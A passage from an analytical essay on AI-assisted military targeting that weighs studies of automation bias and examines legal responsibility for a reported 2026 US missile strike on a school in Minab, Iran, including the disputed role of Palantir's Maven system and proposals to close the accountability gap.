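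AI improved cancer detection in a large Swedish screening trial, so the evidence above does not prove that it makes decisions worse overall. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. AI also reduced their reading work and did not increase false alarms.

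The results are compatible. Suppose the software misses 10 of 100 cancers. On the British figures, unaided radiologists would find about 7 of those 10, and radiologists using the software would find about 4, so they would miss about 3 more. But if the software helps them find more than 3 extra cancers among the other 90, patients as a group are better off.

However, mammography is close to ideal by Hinds's own test of suitability. The goal is clear, hospitals have huge archives of images, and follow-up reveals many of the mistakes within a few years. Targeting fits the test less well because an enemy may try to deceive its attacker, and an army that bombs a house may never find out who was inside.

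Experiments with soldiers are recent and give Stewart and Hinds less support than one might expect. In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young people of similar education from an earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers' statistical model estimates rates of about 8% and 18% when the advice was wrong.

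Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes everyone who did not switch answers and, judging by the number of trials, seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

*Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real conditions. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They found aversion to the algorithm instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), researchers apparently describing the same work add that participants approved strikes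 more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information closed the gap. They also stress that this is a single study. Making officers readier to approve a strike is an improvement only if the recommendation is sound.

These studies are a good reason not to assume that soldiers will defer to software. They do not show how an officer would treat her hundredth recommendation of the week after the first ninety-nine were right. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for a run of correct recommendations to build that trust. Kahn and her colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

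### What better software would change

Some of the AI failures that Stewart and Hinds cited in their 2023 post are out of date. They cited facial recognition that misidentified people with darker skin, fatal crashes of self-driving cars, and a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a mathematical problem fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in three months. GPT-4 is long obsolete and current models can do research-level mathematics, so its old scores don't show what software can do in 2026.

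Other examples in the post mainly concern old data and model updates rather than weak software. Navigation programs ignored changed road conditions because their data were old, which would mislead a better program too. GPT-4's score fell between versions of a model with the same name, so an army has to test a system again after an update. In June 2026 the ICRC was still warning that opponents may manipulate data and that good data from war zones are scarce.

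Hinds's doubts about inferring intentions and about moving a system from one war to another depend more on how good the software is. A strong enough system might detect that the map was two years old, find the clinic's web page and request a drone flight before it recommended anything. Relying on it could be more reasonable than relying on an exhausted staff. An extra human check might introduce errors, as it apparently did on the Vincennes. Hinds's advice on cross-checking would then need revising, but her underlying test would still be whether the commander's reliance was reasonable given what else the commander could have known.

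Hinds's point about no-strike lists does not depend on the quality of the software, because a house missing from the list does not become a military objective when a better program finds it. No program can observe Tuesday's pattern of life on Monday, either. A commander could let software do more of the searching but would still have to make sure that a person or a program had done it.

More accurate software could make automation bias worse and still protect civilians. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and officers catch half the errors, so the army carries out five wrong strikes. If a better system is wrong only once in 100 recommendations, but its officers have grown complacent and catch one error in ten, the expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.9.

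But if the faster system leads the army to process 1,000 recommendations in the time it used to spend on 100, the expected number of wrong strikes rises to nine. The army then wrongly attacks nearly twice as many places, even though the software is ten times as accurate. This makes the warning about speed more convincing than the one about unreliable machines.

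## The Minab school strike and responsibility for unlawful harm

In 2024, Swissinfo asked Hinds how anyone could hold countries accountable for AI-assisted strikes when no law existed. She replied that there is no "lawless space" in armed conflict and that existing accountability frameworks apply whatever tools an army uses. An inquiry into such a strike could examine whether the commander reasonably relied on the system's output and took all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm.

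Hinds claims that the rules cover every attack, which is compatible with wanting a treaty to make them clearer. But the rules can cover a strike without anyone being held responsible for it. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons expressly leaves accountability outside its scope.

### The strike and the inquiry

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media put the total at 168.

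The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) reported that it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images the newspaper reviewed showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

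Later reports suggest that the military had chances to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Those warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

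AI's role is less clear. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision support system, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Semafor added that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a known, fixed one. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Outlook India reported the same month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

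These accounts could all be roughly true. If Maven only displayed a label that was already wrong, it did not cause the original error, but officers may have assumed that somebody had checked what it displayed. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* (Völkerrechtsblog) likewise doubts that one can separate "human error" from the systems through which people view intelligence.

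The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account. It opened an investigation in March, and on 19 May the head of Central Command said it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased.

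A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or a side effect of bombing the base. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

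### Applying Hinds's two questions

Hinds does not appear to have commented on Minab. What follows applies her test to the press reports, and the answers are not hers.

Her first question was about relying on an AI system's output. If Semafor's sources are right, the commander relied mainly on an agency's label in a database. The commander still needed a good reason to trust that label. It was about ten years out of date, and the target was a fixed building in an attack the military had planned in advance. By Hinds's standard for deliberate targeting, a single old label seems no better a basis for an attack than a single system's output.

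The pace of the campaign is a possible defence. O'Connor reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But planners had presumably listed many of the fixed targets long before the war, so the rush on the day does not explain why nobody had rechecked this one. If they assembled the list in the last few days, the rush explains more, but it also raises the question of why someone ordered strikes faster than the staff could check the targets.

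Several precautions would have taken little effort. An officer could have looked at a recent satellite image or searched online, since the school appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Semafor, citing Reuters. Someone could also have postponed the strike on this target and gone ahead with the others. Article 52's presumption in favour of schools applies only when there is doubt, and officers who trusted the label may have had none. The warnings matter partly because they should have made those officers doubt the label.

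On the reported facts, then, the reliance was probably unreasonable and the precautions were probably inadequate. That would violate the duty to verify targets even if every officer sincerely believed the building was a barracks. But most of these facts come from leaks. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is ill suited to giving the public quick clarity after attacks that kill civilians. Minab illustrates the difficulty, because the test depends on what particular people knew and the attacker holds that evidence. These missing facts would probably decide the matter:

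- **What the warnings covered.** It would be very hard to defend ignoring a warning about the Minab site itself. If the platform put the same alert on thousands of old records, officers may have learned to click past it, and more of the blame would belong to whoever launched the campaign without clearing the backlog.
- **When anyone last looked at a current image of the building**, and whether the officer who approved the strike saw it.
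- **What Maven did with the record.** It may have only displayed the label, or it may have ranked the target highly, or left out the date and the warning.
- **How much time reviewers had, and who decided that.** Fifty teams working around the clock could have given each of 1,000 targets more than an hour. Five teams could have given each about seven minutes.
- **Where the analyst's note went**, and who in the chain of command could have read it.

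### Who could be held responsible

It is easiest to establish the responsibility of the United States as a state. Under customary law, and under a rule the country accepted in the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. This doesn't require finding a guilty officer or proving intent. The analyst, the intelligence agency and Central Command all belong to the same state, so it cannot easily excuse itself by saying one office didn't know what another knew.

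It would be hard to find a court to hear a claim over the strike. The International Court of Justice can hear only cases between states that have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. When Iran sued over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, it relied on two treaties that gave the court jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. One of those treaties ended in 2019 and the other concerns civil aviation, so Iran would struggle to bring a similar case about the school.

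Individual criminal responsibility is harder to prove. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An officer who believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack civilians.

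The UN mission relied on recklessness instead. Reckless people know of a serious risk and take it without justification, while negligent people fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target, though he thinks it could have made a more convincing case. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, also argues that a strike may be criminal if the people who carried it out were reckless, even if they call it a mistake.

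Marta Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. She accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to argue otherwise. This inference may be too quick, because a criminal court has to convict a particular person for what that person knew. The analyst who noticed the changes did not order the strike, and whoever ordered it may never have seen the note or the warnings.

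A court also needs jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this war, but that might expose Iranian officials to prosecution as well. A referral by the UN Security Council would face an American veto.

Prosecution looks more promising under American military law, at least in principle. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) doubts that the failures necessarily amounted to a war crime under the Rome Statute and prefers Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), he explains that prosecutors would need to prove only that a legal duty existed and that someone culpably neglected it. Human Rights Watch (2026) has called on the United States to discipline or prosecute those responsible.

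But the armed forces would have to prosecute their own members, and the precedents are discouraging. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military's investigation found violations of the law of war, but concluded that they were not war crimes because they were unintentional. The military disciplined 16 people and charged nobody. It punished no one after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

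Under the doctrine of command responsibility, senior commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine does not apply if everyone below the commander was merely careless, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Prosecutors also cannot treat Maven as the subordinate, because software cannot form criminal intent and a commander cannot punish it. A commander remains directly responsible for her own orders, including an order to use the software or to strike faster than people could check.

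Palantir could argue that its product, Maven, worked as designed if the label was wrong before it reached the system. A claim against Palantir would be stronger if the software hid a warning or made an old record look recent. Even then, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors from many design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company may also know little about how an army used its product. Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven at the time, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the model had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

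### If an autonomous weapon had chosen the school

Suppose an officer had sent armed drones over Minab, instead of firing a missile at a building on a target list, and had given them a target profile for Revolutionary Guard buildings based on their walls, roofs and layout. An hour later, one drone matches the former barracks to the profile and attacks it, although nobody had picked out that building.

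The United States would still be responsible for the drone's attack, because its forces activated it. An inquiry would ask whether the officer could have foreseen, when she activated the drone, that the profile might match civilian buildings in a city. She probably could have, since many schools have walls and some occupy old military buildings. The violation might therefore be easier to prove than in the real case, where investigators have to trace a label through several offices.

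The criminal case would change more. A charge of intentionally attacking the school would be even weaker, because nobody chose the school as a target. Prosecutors would have to argue that activating the weapon was reckless. The officer could reply that she could not have predicted this strike, but if she knew the weapon was that unpredictable, she had a strong reason not to use it in a city. Her defence would be better if she had relied on tests that looked careful but wrongly showed almost no errors. Attention would then turn to the testers, who might have been negligent without committing any war crime.

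Command responsibility would still depend on a crime by the officer, because the drone, like Maven, cannot be a subordinate. The manufacturer would be more exposed to liability, because its recognition software picked the target. But if the Pentagon had knowingly accepted a certain error rate, the company could say that the drone met its specifications.

If a treaty prohibited the use of such weapons in populated areas, investigators could prove a violation from the location alone, without reconstructing what the officer expected the drone to do. This is a good reason to want new rules even if the existing ones already apply.

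### The dispute over the accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when unlawful or wrongful harm occurs and no person or state can be held responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would create such a gap. He thought that if a weapon really makes its own choices, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for them, and pointless to punish the machine. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in 2015 and also pointed to legal obstacles, such as the protection of contractors.

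Sparrow's argument does not fit the real strike, in which people compiled the target data, ignored the warnings and ordered the attack. It fits the drone version better, but it still leaves out the officer's choice to use a weapon she could not predict, for which she can fairly be blamed. It is harder to say whether blame for taking a risk is enough when more than a hundred children have died, but the same problem already arises with drunk drivers. The responsibility gap seems most real when the officer took reasonable care and the test results were misleading.

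Others think existing law is sufficient if states enforce it. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer, defended that view in 2016, arguing that commanders remain accountable for the weapons they choose to use. His view fits the reported facts of Minab fairly well. The law already has rules on verifying targets and penalties for neglecting a duty. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site, but nine months later the military had published nothing. Adequate rules are little comfort to the families if enforcement depends on the attacker investigating itself and it repeatedly declines to do so in public.

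The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2022 that the gap lies instead in accidental civilian harm that breaks no rule, for which the law of war has long lacked accountability. She argued that AI draws attention to this problem and may make it worse. She has proposed that states pay for such harm under a system of "war torts", modelled on ordinary tort law, which makes people compensate those they injure even when they have committed no crime.

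Ignoring the warnings at Minab, as reported, probably did break a rule, so the strike is not a clear example of this. But suppose that the school had moved into the building three weeks before the war, that analysts had checked images from the previous month, and that no warning existed and nothing online mentioned the move. The same children would have died, perhaps without any violation, and their families would have had no right to compensation. This would be true whether a person, Maven or a drone had picked the target.

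More strikes also mean more such accidents. O'Connor reports that 13,000 targets had been struck within a month. If reasonable care still left one mistake in every thousand, 13 strikes would be wrong. All 13 might be lawful, and a commander judged by Hinds's two questions would be cleared each time.

Crootof's proposal would cover those cases, and families would not have to prove what an officer knew. But states would have to agree to it, and the United States has generally preferred to make condolence payments at its own discretion. Compensation for accidents could also let a government pay the families after a strike like Minab and never explain who ignored the warnings. The proposal would therefore have to supplement investigations and prosecutions, and the Pentagon would still need to publish its findings.
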